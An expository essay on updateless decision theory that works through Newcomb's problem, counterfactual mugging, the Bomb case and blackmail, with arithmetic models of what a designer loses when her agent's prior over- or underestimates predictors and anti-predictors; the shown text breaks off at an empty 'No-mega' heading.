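# When the designer of an updateless agent is wrong about predictors

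## What is an updateless agent, and whose beliefs does it act on?

An updateless agent ranks complete plans of action by the probabilities it started with, before it had observed anything. It then carries out the best plan whatever it observes, even when its revised probabilities favour another act. Wei Dai proposed this kind of agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateful agent follows the usual advice in decision theory, which is to revise its probabilities in light of everything it has learned and then take the act with the best expected outcome.

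The difference matters most when an agent deals with predictors. A predictor is any party that forecasts what the agent will do, or would do in some situation, and acts on the forecast. It might be a programmer who has read the agent's source code or, in thought experiments, a near-infallible being called Omega.

If the agent is a machine, its starting probabilities may come from its designer, who can be wrong. She may expect the machine to meet predictors that are very rare, or fail to think of predictors that reward the opposite of the behavior she had in mind. The harm from such a mistake depends on how the agent uses the probabilities she gave it, which is easiest to explain with two puzzles.

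### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box.

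Four decision theories deal with the boxes as follows.

- On causal decision theory, an agent compares acts by what they bring about, and since nothing it does now can change the contents of the boxes, it takes both and is $1,000 better off than if it had left one behind.
- On evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed, and it one-boxes, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there.
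- On functional decision theory, as Levinstein and Soares (2020) define it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent asks which output of its decision function would give the best outcome, and it one-boxes, because the predictor's model of the agent yields (nearly always) the same output as the agent.
- On updateless decision theory, an agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff by its prior, and it one-boxes if that prior treats the forecast as following the policy.

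With a 99% predictor, agents that one-box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and agents that two-box can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but deny that they settle which choice is rational. They usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a rational person should not be blamed for getting the smaller prize. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the act she forecasts, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

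### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which updateless and evidential agents choose differently. They choose alike in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there sees nothing before choosing that would reveal what the predictor did. In Nesov's case, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and predicts well. The agent first hears of this when Omega explains the arrangement and reports that the coin came up tails.

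There are two branches here, a branch being one possible course of events, including those that did not happen. Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin need not even be fair. If heads has probability *h*, paying is worth $10,000*h* − $100(1 − *h*), which is above zero whenever *h* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%.

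Once an updateful agent learns that the coin landed tails, it sets *h* to zero. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. This is true of both causal and evidential agents. An evidential agent may regard its paying as excellent evidence that Omega predicts payment, but that prediction earns money only on heads, and the coin landed tails.

Both kinds of agent would have accepted the deal if someone had offered it early enough. The LessWrong reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an evidential agent would have to receive the offer before learning how the coin fell. A causal agent may need the offer earlier. If Omega makes its forecast by scanning the agent and simulating it, a causal agent regards the simulation as out of its reach after the scan, and it declines to commit even while the coin is still in the air.

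The updateless agent pays. It can be certain that tails came up and that the $100 will bring nothing back, but it does not let that certainty change the weights by which it ranks policies. By those weights, paying is still worth $4,950. The sum stays positive because of a cross-branch dependence, meaning that the payoff in one branch (heads) depends on what the agent would do in another (tails). An agent that updates drops the heads branch from its calculation, and that branch contains the only benefit of paying. Nesov ended by asking his readers whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, and he did not claim to have shown that paying is right.

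### The updateless rule

A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define it as a map from observations to actions. With two possible observations and two available acts, there are four policies, and the number grows quickly as observations or acts are added.

Write P(w) for the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(π, w) for the payoff that an agent with policy π gets in that world. The expected value of the policy is

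EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w), summed over all worlds w.

An updateless agent adopts the policy that makes this sum largest. In the procedure McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent does the whole calculation before it uses any input. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up the action its policy prescribes for that observation and takes it. It never has to calculate an expected value again as long as it remembers the policy.

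An agent that chooses one act at a time can end up with a worse policy than one that chooses the whole policy at once. In an example from the LessWrong article, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and lets it choose between $10 and $20. The same person also simulates what the agent would have chosen on the other result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Always taking $20 is worth $20, always taking $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth zero. An agent that chooses each act separately might happen to expect that it would take $10 on tails. On heads, choosing $20 would then earn it nothing, so it takes $10, and the same reasoning leads it to take $10 on tails. Dai's first version of the theory could get stuck in this way, and he later fixed it by having the agent compare whole policies.

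The formula also doesn't specify how to calculate U(π, w) when w contains a predictor. In all the cases here, the forecast varies with the policy, so an agent with a policy of one-boxing mostly finds a full box. Soares and Fallenstein point out that accounting for this link is separate from choosing whole policies. If an agent chose whole policies but evaluated them causally, a predictor working from an old copy of its source code could still exploit it, because the agent would treat the old copy's behaviour as independent of its own. In Dai's theory, the agent takes account of logical connections between itself and any model of itself. Nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of those connections when Soares and Fallenstein wrote, and the puzzles simply stipulate them.

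### Being updateless does not mean refusing to learn

The name "updateless" misleads people. One reader of Nesov's post took it to mean that the agent settles on its behaviour now and never adapts it, and another replied that an updateless agent can act differently in different circumstances. A policy assigns acts to observations, so the agent's response can depend on any detail of the evidence, as long as the policy specifies that response in advance.

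Dai's own example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent watches the draws and, before each one, states a probability that the next ball is red. It gets a logarithmic score, which honest probabilities maximize on average. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent therefore starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and then to 3/8 if the second is red too. It never updates, but it gives the same answers as an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

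The agreement is no accident. Suppose that the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes in that world. One can then group the worlds by observation x and rewrite the sum as

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × [ Σ P(w | x) × U(π(x), w) ],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over worlds. Only one act, π(x), appears inside each bracket, so the agent can maximise the brackets separately. And each bracket is the very quantity that an updateful agent maximises once it has seen x. The two agents do the same thing.

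In counterfactual mugging the supposition fails. The act on tails affects the payoff on heads, so it turns up in a bracket where it does not belong, and the sum no longer splits. Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy anyway, and the rewritten sum shows where "usually" stops: the agents can part ways only where there is cross-branch dependence. (Whether an agent can learn its way out of a bad prior is a harder matter, because the prior also governs which responses to evidence look worthwhile.)

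### Why a designer might want one

Soares and Fallenstein argue for this with a story about blackmail. A machine has grown rich trading stocks. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly, and writes a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. The machine can stop the virus only by wiring him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the machine will pay.

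Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays the $100 million because refusing would lose it at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. He never releases it against a machine with a policy of refusing, so that machine loses nothing.

The designer chooses between these two machines before the researcher has read any code. I think even a convinced causal decision theorist should therefore build the machine that refuses, because her choice of code causes the researcher to hold back. A designer doesn't need to take a side on Newcomb's problem to want an agent that chooses by policy.

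The designer might instead build a causal agent and leave it to improve itself. The agent would have a motive to do so, because an agent that prefers one action beforehand and another in the moment gains by committing itself in advance. The LessWrong article counts this against such designs because self-modification is risky. Soares and Fallenstein add that the repair would be incomplete. A causal agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday will prepare for predictors who study it from Tuesday on. It sees no reason to guard against one who copied its code on Monday, since nothing it does now can affect the copy.

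A more general argument for updatelessness is that updating on every observation and then taking the best act is itself a policy. An updateless agent chooses among all policies, so it can always choose that one, whereas an updateful agent cannot always imitate the others. The updateless agent's expected utility, calculated from the prior, is therefore never lower and sometimes higher. The guarantee holds only when expected utility is calculated from the prior. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* accepts the argument on the condition that one trusts the prior, and adds that in setting up a decision problem we assume that the prior describes reality.

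### Three priors that the puzzles treat as one

When Nesov writes that Omega's coin is fair, the figure of ½ is the coin's actual chance of landing tails in the puzzle, the probability that anyone building an agent for that world would assign, and the number the agent uses in its calculation. These cannot differ in the puzzle, so nobody distinguishes them. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that we generally assume the agent's prior equals the probabilities in the problem description. Nesov's story opens with the coin already showing tails, so the theorist has to reset the probability to 50–50 before giving it to the agent. A real agent would have existed for a while and gathered good evidence that it was in this situation. It would also need a prior that contained nothing else relevant to the choice, which is difficult to achieve.

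The probabilities stated in the problem describe the world, so an outside evaluator should use them to score a policy. If the coin is fair, agents that pay average $4,950 more than agents that refuse, whatever anyone believes about the coin.

The designer's beliefs are what she would bet on while writing the code. In Dai's original scheme, she codes them directly into the agent by listing the possible worlds it should care about and including how much each one counts in its preferences. A comment under his post summarizes the rule as "do what my creator would want me to do": the agent acts as if its creator had had time to write out the best response to every possible input, judged by the creator's own expected utility at the time of coding. *UDT Agents as Deontologists* (2010) describes an updateless agent as caring about possible worlds according to how probable they seemed when someone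 wrote its source code. A reader asked, "Seemed to who?", and the post now specifies the agent's builders.

"The agent's own beliefs" can mean the starting weights in its code, which it uses to rank policies, or the beliefs it would report today, after all it has seen. The two may be quite different, and an updateless agent does not use today's beliefs to rank policies. The starting weights also do not need to match the designer's beliefs. In an imagined dialogue in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, one speaker proposes giving a machine exactly our own prior, and the other points out that we do not know precisely what our own prior is.

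Counterfactual mugging shows how much the three can differ. Suppose the designer is certain that the coin is fair and codes in ½, but its actual chance of heads is 1/200. The agent follows the updateless rule correctly and pays. The designer would calculate the policy's expected value as $4,950, but it is actually (1/200) × $10,000 − (199/200) × $100, an expected loss of $49.50. Or suppose that the coin is fair and she believes so, but she enters 1/200 by mistake. The agent again follows the rule correctly, but now it refuses to pay and forgoes an expected $4,950 that she would have wanted it to pursue.

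Preventing errors in how the designer's beliefs are transferred to the agent calls for careful engineering. The problem is harder when she transfers her beliefs faithfully but is wrong about the world. The designer's prior is the set of probabilities she fixes before deployment and that determine the choice of the agent's policy. This prior is misspecified if it gives badly wrong weight, or none, to a possibility that matters to that choice.

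A designer can overestimate how many predictors her agent will meet, or how accurate they will be, and so give it a policy of passing up small certain gains in a world where hardly anyone is predicting what it does. She can also give no weight to anti-predictors, which reserve the better outcome for agents they expect to two-box, or to refuse where the usual predictor rewards agreement. A commenter on Nesov's post invented one called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the designer has never thought of such a being, the sum used to rank her agent's policies has no term for it.

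## What does it cost to overestimate predictors?

An agent that one-boxes gives up $1,000, and it gets nothing in return if nobody has predicted its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for functional decision theory only in problems where "the agent's beliefs are accurate", so their comparison excludes this loss. The loss matters to a designer because her agent will one-box as long as her prior favors it. Her potential loss varies with how often the contents of the boxes depend on what the agent would choose, and with how much the agent gives up when they don't.

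### A model of the mistake

Suppose that an agent meets many pairs of boxes with Newcomb's payoffs. In a share *p* of these encounters, a predictor has filled the opaque box according to her forecast, which is right with probability *q* whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. In the other encounters, the contents have nothing to do with the agent. Perhaps someone tossed a coin, or always leaves the box empty. The agent cannot tell the two kinds of encounter apart, so it needs one policy for both. (This is simple arithmetic on Newcomb's payoffs, made for the purpose and not taken from the literature.)

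Write *r* for the chance that the opaque box is full when there is no predictor. The agent's expected takings per encounter are

one-boxing: *pq* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*)*r* × $1,000,000

two-boxing: *p*(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*)*r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms with *r* are the same in both lines and cancel. It makes no difference to the comparison whether the unpredicted boxes are mostly full or mostly empty. One-boxing beats two-boxing by

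*p*(2*q* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The factor 2*q* − 1 is the gap between a one-boxer's chance of finding the money when there is a predictor, *q*, and a two-boxer's chance, 1 − *q*. For a 99% predictor it is 0.98. Three values of *p* then give these results:

- With *p* = 0.01, one-boxing is ahead by $9,800 − $1,000 = $8,800 per encounter.
- With *p* = 0.0001, it is behind by $902, since the rare predictor adds only $98 on average.
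- With *p* = 0, it is behind by the full $1,000.

The two policies break even when one encounter in 980 involves a predictor. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) finds that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff on the evidential calculation once a predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. This is the same threshold, because a group of one 99% accurate predictor and 979 people who guess by tossing a coin is right 50.05% of the time.

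A wrong prior costs money only if it leads to the wrong policy. A designer who believes that every encounter involves a predictor, when only one in a hundred does, loses nothing, because one-boxing is the better policy at either frequency. If only one in 10,000 does, her agent loses $902 per encounter on average. The average loss from one-boxing can't exceed $1,000 per encounter, provided that the predictors do no worse than chance and that there are no anti-predictors, which would add a negative term to the sum.

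If a designer gives no weight to predictors and builds a two-boxer, but every encounter involves a 99% predictor, her mistake costs $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 per encounter on average.

This is why one-boxing is the cheaper mistake at these payoffs, which matters most when the designer is unsure of *p*. The formula is linear in *p*, so if she knows *q*, she can use her average estimate of *p*. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that there are no predictors and a 1% chance that they are behind a fifth of encounters. Her average is 0.002, which makes the expected payoff of one-boxing $960 higher, so she should build a one-boxer even though she is almost certain that it will lose $1,000 every time.

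The asymmetry doesn't settle the matter if she has good reason to put *p* below 1 in 980. Losses can also add up over many encounters, even though the loss in each is capped. At *p* = 0.0001, an agent that one-boxes with 10,000 pairs of boxes gives up $10 million and can expect to meet one real predictor, which earns it $980,000. A designer who expects predictors everywhere may also build an agent that treats ordinary choices as Newcomb's problem and gives something up in those too.

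### When the sure money is larger

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *p*(2*q* − 1) is greater than the sure sum divided by the prize. In Newcomb's problem that ratio is 1 to 1,000, so a little predictive power is enough. Neal notes that if the prize is only ten times the sure sum, the predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time. In the table, the prize stays at $1,000,000 and the predictor's accuracy at 99%, while the amount in the transparent box rises.

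| Sure money | Share of encounters that must involve a predictor for one-boxing to pay | Most that one-boxing by mistake can cost | Most that two-boxing by mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $979,000 |
| $100,000 | 10.2% | $100,000 | $880,000 |
| $490,000 | 50% | $490,000 | $490,000 |
| $900,000 | 91.8% | $900,000 | $80,000 |

At $490,000 the two mistakes are equally expensive, and above that the designer should worry more about overestimating predictors than about missing them.

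People have played a low-stakes version of Newcomb's problem with no predictor. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants a sure $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. They said that an AI system had already predicted each person's choice and that the second box held $3 only if it had predicted one-boxing. The system predicted nothing, so *p* was zero. Even so, 41% to 45% of participants told this gave up the dollar, compared with 15% to 26% of those told that a random device had set the contents.

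The shift toward one-boxing cut earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the supposed system predicted. The lower figure fits a second box that is always full, and the higher figure fits one that is always empty. A one-boxer gives up $1 in both cases, which is a quarter of the $4 available when the second box is full and all the money available when it is empty.

When the uncertain prize is three times the guaranteed one, one-boxing pays only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the AI groups of the second study estimated the system's accuracy at about 62% on average, without having seen any record of its performance. The system predicted nothing, so this estimate was too high, but it was still too low to justify one-boxing, which at 62% accuracy returns an average of 72 cents for each guaranteed dollar given up. Some participants may have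 had much higher estimates, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar figures, so overestimating the system's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. In an exploratory analysis, people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to one-box, so knowing the technology may not protect a designer from the same mistake.

### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a much more lopsided case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and whoever takes it will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if she expected it to take Right, or nothing if she expected it to take Left. Her error rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never deal with a predictor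 again.

Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. A functional agent takes Left, and so does an updateless agent whose prior matches the story. MacAskill regards the choice of Left as a refutation of functional decision theory, but we can compare the losses from the two policies without deciding what a rational agent would do.

A policy of taking Left costs the error rate times the value of the agent's life, because the bomb is there only when the predictor has made a mistake. A policy of taking Right costs $100. (This assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. As one commenter under MacAskill's essay points out, if it saw an empty Left box, a real bomb can only mean that the predictor erred, and an updateless agent would then take Right.)

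If we value the life at $10 million for illustration, Left has a lower expected cost than Right only when the predictor's error rate is below $100 ÷ $10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. At MacAskill's error rate, the expected cost of Left is about 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, far less than the $100 price of Right. At an error rate of 1%, the expected cost of Left is $100,000, a thousand times the price of Right.

If the designer codes in MacAskill's figure and the real rate is 1%, her agent loses $99,900 per encounter relative to one that pays. If she instead builds an agent that pays and the predictor is nearly perfect, she loses at most $100. Doubting the predictor too much is therefore the cheaper mistake here, the reverse of Newcomb's problem.

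The confidence that Left requires would also be very hard to justify. A designer would need a record of about 300,000 forecasts without a single error before she could be 95% confident that the predictor's error rate was below 1 in 100,000. The story about the predictor might also be false. Another commenter recommends Right because "it is more probable that you are misinformed about the predictor". If there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bomb would be in Left whatever the agent's policy, Right has the lower expected cost even if the predictor, supposing she exists, never errs. A designer therefore has to be at least 99.999% sure that somebody was predicting the agent's choice to favor Left, whereas in Newcomb's problem she could favor one-boxing while thinking it 99.8% likely that nobody was predicting anything.

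Abram Demski defends Left in the same comments using the probabilities that define the problem, and given those probabilities he is right that Left has the lower expected loss. But a designer has to estimate the probabilities herself, and an error far too small to notice in most engineering would reverse the answer.

The blackmail story has a similar threshold. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the ransom is $1,000, the threatened damage is $1,000,000, and the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing costs $900 in expectation and paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but refusing would then cost only $110. Perhaps they meant 0.11%.) If the designer relies on 0.09% and the true rate is 1%, a policy of refusing costs an expected $10,000 per blackmailer,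 ten times the ransom.

### How common predictors are

A designer will find little help in the literature for choosing *p*. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, as saying that a Newcomb problem with a 90% predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life examples of Newcomb problems that philosophers had proposed and concluded that none qualified. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems "common in practice". They have in mind cooperation, contracts and threats, where people act on what they expect of each other. They add that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

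Neal takes a position between these. He thinks someone with enough money and "flexible ethical principles" could stage a real Newcomb problem today using only statistics about people, but that nobody is likely to do it.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a predictor. If any party that acts on an expectation about the agent is a predictor, *p* may be large, but many of those parties will be bad at forecasting. If only a near-perfect simulator counts, *q* is high and *p* may be close to zero. The model depends on the product *p*(2*q* − 1), so a designer who takes *p* from the broad definition and *q* from the narrow one will overestimate it badly.

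### How accurate they are

A predictor's overall record can be misleading too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls, in a passage that Neal quotes, that when he first met the problem he saw no mystery in a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Surely almost everyone takes both boxes, he thought, so she can forecast two-boxing for everybody. (He soon learned that opinion was far more divided.)

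Suppose a predictor scores 90%, but is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so nobody ever finds the million. A designer who saw only the score and set *q* to 0.9 would expect one-boxing to earn $799,000 more than two-boxing, when it actually earns $1,000 less.

To avoid this error, she needs separate accuracies for people who one-box and people who two-box. If these are *q*₁ and *q*₂, the factor 2*q* − 1 in the model becomes *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1. For Stalnaker's imagined predictor that is 0 + 1 − 1, which is zero, as it should be. Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a high overall success rate leaves Newcomb's problem underspecified for this reason. Neal replies that it is natural to read the problem as stipulating equal accuracy on both groups. That is a fair reading of a thought experiment, but a designer working from a real predictor's record has to check whether the two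 accuracies are equal.

Even the right two numbers are useless if somebody made them up. In a 1992 experiment that Neal discusses, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a new program had analyzed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points and the other might hold 250. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both. By those figures, one-boxers gave up 20 points but could expect (0.92 − 0.17) × 250 = 187.5 more from the second box, and 65% of the participants one-boxed.

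There was no program, and Shafir and Tversky don't report how they filled the second box. Neal guesses that they always put the 250 points in. If so, every one-boxer lost 20 points. Their choice made sense given the false figures they had, so they were in much the same position as an agent with a faithful calculation and a bad prior.

### What they track

The hardest overestimate to notice is assuming that a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's policy when it doesn't. A predictor can have an excellent record, equally good on one-boxers and two-boxers, without considering that policy. In MacAskill's example, the predictor goes by nationality, filling the box for Scots because they tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. He also imagines a predictor who goes by the agent's past choices, and one who paints the transparent box in the agent's favorite color so that the agent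 will struggle to leave it behind.

Neal gives an example of how convincing such a record can look. Four-fifths of the population are in a group where 5% one-box, and the rest are in a group where 55% do. The predictor looks only at which group a person is in. She fills the box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Her forecasts are right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. With *q* = 0.77, one-boxing comes out $539,000 ahead in the model, and a survey of winnings would show the same gap.

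The whole gap arises because most one-boxers belong to the smaller group, where the box is always full. Within that group, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. In the larger group, two-boxers are also $1,000 ahead on average. Changing an agent's policy without changing its group doesn't change what is in the box, so these encounters count as unpredicted in the model. A designer who sees the 77% and counts these encounters toward *p* enters 77% predictors when she should enter none.

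Neal shows that people who know their group and how the predictor treats it should regard the boxes' contents as independent of their choice. People who don't know their group should still expect the forecast to be right 77% of the time whichever way they choose, and under evidential decision theory they should then one-box. Neal thinks they should take both boxes anyway.

MacAskill objects to functional decision theory on the grounds that most ways of predicting someone involve nothing like running their decision procedure. The theory therefore seems to recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem that was supposed to motivate it. He also thinks the original case for one-boxing did not depend on how the predictor worked.

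Pragmatic functional decision theory, a variant from 2026, accepts the two-boxing and does not count it as a flaw. An agent using it starts from the act that causal decision theory recommends, then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process, such as a simulation of itself. It tests each match by ordinary means, such as searching for an input on which the two disagree, and assigns a probability to the match being real. If the match is real, the other process will follow the agent's policy. If not, nothing in the world will respond to that policy. The agent departs from the causal act only if some policy does better given that probability, which plays the same role as *p* in the model.

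Nationality doesn't pass this test, because no choice of policy will make an agent Scottish. On this theory, a Scot who one-boxes overestimates the predictor, who knows where he comes from but nothing about how he decides. If he takes both boxes, he gets $1,001,000. The theory also suggests using randomized trials to test anyone who claims to be a predictor. In Neal's example, a designer could randomly assign policies to members of the same group and would find that one-boxers' boxes were full no more often than two-boxers'.

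The advice is sound for a single Scot, but if Scots in general take it and the predictor keeps her statistics up to date, she will stop filling their boxes. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski doubts that one should one-box against methods this weak, but he thinks an agent's choice may be evidence about its group. Suppose a tenth of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children and two-box partly because of it. If one of them decided differently, the others plausibly would too.

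Demski suspects that a shift of 10% may be too small to change the prediction, but at Newcomb's stakes it might still be worth something. If the designer has no idea how the Scots divide, and the predictor goes by the majority, shifting a tenth of them has about a one in ten chance of changing the majority. A one in a thousand chance would already make up for the $1,000 given up by one-boxing. This assumes that the Scots' choices really are correlated, which their shared nationality does not establish.

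Such a link is more plausible for a designer who makes many copies of one machine than for any Scot. If every copy has the same policy, and the predictor sorts machines by model and learns from how earlier copies chose, the predictor's forecast for later copies will follow the policy the designer picked. The predictor will judge the first copies she meets by what she already assumed about machines of that kind.

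## What changes when some predictors punish one-boxing?

Without anti-predictors, one-boxing by mistake costs at most $1,000 per encounter. But an anti-predictor puts the million in the box only for agents she expects to two-box, so a one-boxer who meets her misses both the million and the $1,000. A designer who knows exactly how common and how accurate ordinary predictors are can still build the wrong agent if she leaves out anti-predictors.

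### What an anti-predictor responds to

Anti-predictors differ in which fact about the agent they act on, and that determines whether the agent can protect itself.

The simplest anti-predictor forecasts what the agent will do with the boxes in front of it, and fills the opaque box only if she expects it to take both. If the agent knows this, every theory recommends taking both boxes. A causal agent does so as usual. Evidential, functional and updateless agents do so because of the same link between choice and forecast that leads them to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If her forecasts are right 99% of the time, two-boxers can expect $991,000 and one-boxers $10,000.

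The agent can get this money and still one-box elsewhere, because its policy can be to one-box with an ordinary predictor and two-box with an anti-predictor. This anti-predictor harms only agents that can't tell her from an ordinary predictor.

With other payoffs, a causal agent can lose even when it knows the problem it faces. Neal describes the "adversarial offer", which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or walk away. The seller has forecast the buyer's decision and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. At least one box contains $3 whatever she forecast, so a causal agent must expect at least $1.50 on average from one of them, and it buys. If the seller is right about 90% of the agents that buy, those agents get back an average of 30 cents per dollar. Agents that treat the forecast as varying with their choice walk away.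 Neal connects the case with decision instability, since a causal agent that starts to lean toward one box then has reason to think the money is in the other. He wonders whether anyone could set up such a problem in practice.

An anti-predictor can also reward or punish the agent for what it would do in a different problem. Recognizing her then doesn't help, because the agent isn't in the situation where that behavior would occur.

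A predictor may also punish an agent for its code, whatever the agent does. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a predictor scans Carl's brain and punishes him for following causal decision theory. In another, someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Carl can avoid the punishment by acting differently from the copy, but Fiona can't, unless she bases her choice on a coin toss that the copy doesn't share. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as unfair and grant that no decision theory is safe from them.

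If a predictor punishes an agent for its code, the punishment lowers the expected value of every policy the code could follow by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Only the designer can avoid the punishment, by writing a different program.

### Adding anti-predictors to the model

The dangerous case for an agent with Newcomb's boxes is an anti-predictor who looks just like an ordinary predictor. Suppose that ordinary predictors of accuracy *q* are behind a share *p* of encounters, as before, and that anti-predictors of accuracy *s* are behind a further share *r*. (The letter *r* used to stand for the chance that an unpredicted box is full. That chance cancels out again, so the letter is free.) Leaving out the unpredicted boxes, the expected takings per encounter are

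one-boxing: *pq* × $1,000,000 + *r*(1 − *s*) × $1,000,000

two-boxing: *p*(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + *rs* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is ahead by

[*p*(2*q* − 1) − *r*(2*s* − 1)] × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so it is the better policy only if *p*(2*q* − 1) − *r*(2*s* − 1) is greater than 0.001. The table gives some results when both kinds of predictor are right 99% of the time.

| Share with an ordinary predictor (*p*) | Share with an anti-predictor (*r*) | One-boxing minus two-boxing, per encounter |
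|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | +$8,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | +$3,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −$10,800 |
| 0 | 1 | −$981,000 |

A designer who has never thought of anti-predictors uses the top row. If anti-predictors are actually behind 2% of encounters, her agent loses $10,800 by one-boxing when she expected it to gain $8,800, even though her estimate of the ordinary predictors was perfect. In the bottom row, her one-boxer gets $10,000 on average, while a two-boxer would get $991,000.

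Anti-predictors can make two-boxing the better policy even when they are less common than ordinary predictors. If one encounter in 100 involves an ordinary predictor, this happens once anti-predictors are about 90% as common. An ordinary predictor who is wrong 99% of the time has exactly the same effect on the expected payoff as an anti-predictor who is right 99% of the time, so the effect can arise without hostility or intent, for example from a sign error in forecasting software.

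Without anti-predictors, a very small chance of meeting predictors could justify building a one-boxer. For the designer who was 99% sure there were no predictors, one-boxing still came out $960 ahead. Suppose she also sees a 1% chance that anti-predictors account for a tenth of encounters. Her average for *r* is then 0.001, which lowers the value of one-boxing by $980 and leaves it $20 behind two-boxing. An agent that acts on remote possibilities therefore also has to count the ones that favor two-boxing.

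### Rewards for what an agent would do elsewhere

*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, an online post about Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes an "Inverse Newcomb's Problem". The boxes are the usual ones, but the predictor says she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to two-box in the *standard* Newcomb's problem. A functional agent one-boxes in the standard problem, so its opaque box is empty here. It has no reason to leave either box, so it takes both and gets $1,000. A causal agent also takes both and gets $1,001,000.

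The post then puts each agent through both problems, with predictors who make no mistakes:

functional agent: $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,001,000

causal agent: $1,000 + $1,001,000 = $1,002,000

The causal agent ends up $1,000 ahead. According to the post, nobody can show that one predictor is more likely than the other, so functional decision theory is not strictly better than causal decision theory.

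This comparison assumes that the functional agent decides how to act in the standard problem without considering the inverse one. One commenter replied that the agent would two-box in the standard problem if somebody explained the inverse problem to it and winning there was what mattered. An updateless agent does this without an explanation if its prior gives the two problems equal weight. One-boxing in the standard problem would earn it $999,000 more there but lose it $1,000,000 in the inverse problem, so it two-boxes in both and matches the causal agent's $1,002,000. An updateless agent loses the $1,000 only if its prior leaves out the inverse predictor or gives her too little weight.

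With 99% predictors, a policy of one-boxing in the standard problem gains $979,000 over two-boxing for each standard predictor and loses $980,000 for each inverse one. The agent should one-box if standard predictors outnumber inverse ones by more than about one part in a thousand, and two-box otherwise. A designer with no idea which kind is more common has very little basis for choosing a policy. She can't leave the choice to the agent when it meets an inverse predictor, because by then the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty according to what the agent would have done in the standard problem.

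### No-mega

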